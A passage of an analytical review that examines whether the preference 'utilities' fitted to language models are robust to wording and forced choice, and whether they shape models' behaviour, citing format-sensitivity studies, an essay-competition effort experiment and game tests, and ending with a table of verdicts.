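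A defender can reply that developers train models to call all lives equal, and that a forced choice reveals a leaning that the model's neutral answers hide. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But a leaning that appears only when the model can't decline to choose may be only a tie-breaker. We could test this by offering a choice between one Japanese life and five American lives, while keeping the neutral option. If GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it will save the one, but if it values lives equally and uses nationality only to break ties, it will save the five.

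Other changes in format also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer scale, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating greatly changed some cultural preferences and left others almost unchanged. In an informal rerun, rewording the question about lives also weakened GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities. A defender can reply that new wording describes a different state of the world, so the utilities ought to change. If so, the original exchange rate applies to only one description of a rescue and can't be carried over to others.

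Mazeika and colleagues ran their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and put the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities before and after each change were highly correlated.

These results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues, because the correlation across very different outcomes can be high even when the order of similar ones is unstable. Suppose the utilities of the 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and rewording the question shifts each one at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the old and new utilities is then about 0.98, but two countries whose utilities differ by 0.1 will swap order about 36 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the fit also depends on which outcomes are listed. If the utilities predict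 99 per cent of easy choices and 60 per cent of close ones, their overall accuracy is 95 per cent when nine tenths of the pairs are easy and 80 per cent when half are.

### Actions and new situations

Mazeika and colleagues tested behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend entirely on making models choose between two lettered options, but a model that names a painting is still stating a preference rather than acting on it. Probes can also read the utilities from larger models' activations, but this doesn't show that the models use them.

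Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities motivate models. They used seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, though not the strongest available. They first fitted utilities for outcomes involving religions, countries, animal species and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in newer models.

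Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the prompts. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition, leaving out ties:

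| Comparison | Share of wins for the first condition | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could therefore produce better work, and the judges could recognise it. Mentioning harmful outcomes lowered quality, with a win rate of 40.5 per cent against a prompt that mentioned no outcome, so the models did not simply ignore the stakes. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one as large as that of a plea for effort.

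This result counts against treating the utilities as general motives, but it doesn't show that they never affect behaviour. A conscientious translator may care more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The utilities may therefore predict a model's recommendations better than its effort.

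Games test actions more directly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the final round of several games. There are no later moves to plan for in that round, so a wrong prediction can't be due to a mistaken assumption about foresight or discounting. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

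### A verdict on each finding

For each main finding, the table gives a verdict and an experiment that could change the verdict. "Frame-dependent" means the finding holds relative to the choices in the third column.

| Finding | Verdict | Why, or relative to what | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models rank very different outcomes consistently | Invariant | The order survives changes of zero, unit, language and option labels | A reasonable rewording that reorders many outcomes that are far apart |
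| Accuracy is 92 per cent, and rises with capability | Frame-dependent | The list of outcomes and the models tested | Similar results on lists with different shares of close pairs |
| Gaps between utilities have definite ratios | Frame-dependent | The assumed model of errors | Utilities that accurately predict choices among new lotteries |
| Some outcomes have negative utility | Artifact | The zero is arbitrary | Adding "nothing changes" to the list, so that the sign could record a comparison with it |
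| Larger models have more similar utilities | Frame-dependent | The list of outcomes, once each model's average is zero | Similar convergence on questions that divide people |
| GPT-4o trades ten American lives for one Japanese life | Frame-dependent | Forced choice, the original wording and the quantities compared | Choosing one Japanese life over five American lives with a neutral option available |
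| GPT-4o values Japanese lives ten times as highly in general | Artifact, on present evidence | The preference disappears with a neutral option | The same rate across wordings, quantities and decisions in agent tasks |
| Utilities guide behaviour | Frame-dependent | Some support in open-ended answers and advice, none in the quality of written work | Changing a utility and seeing the predicted change in agent tasks |

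Researchers can already run experiments that change a model's utility. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. However, the share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. The next step would be to reverse one preference by training only on pairwise choices, then give the model a task in which it allocates money or medicine without being asked what it prefers. If its allocations also reversed while its other behaviour stayed the same, the utility would predict more than the model's answers to questions about its preferences.
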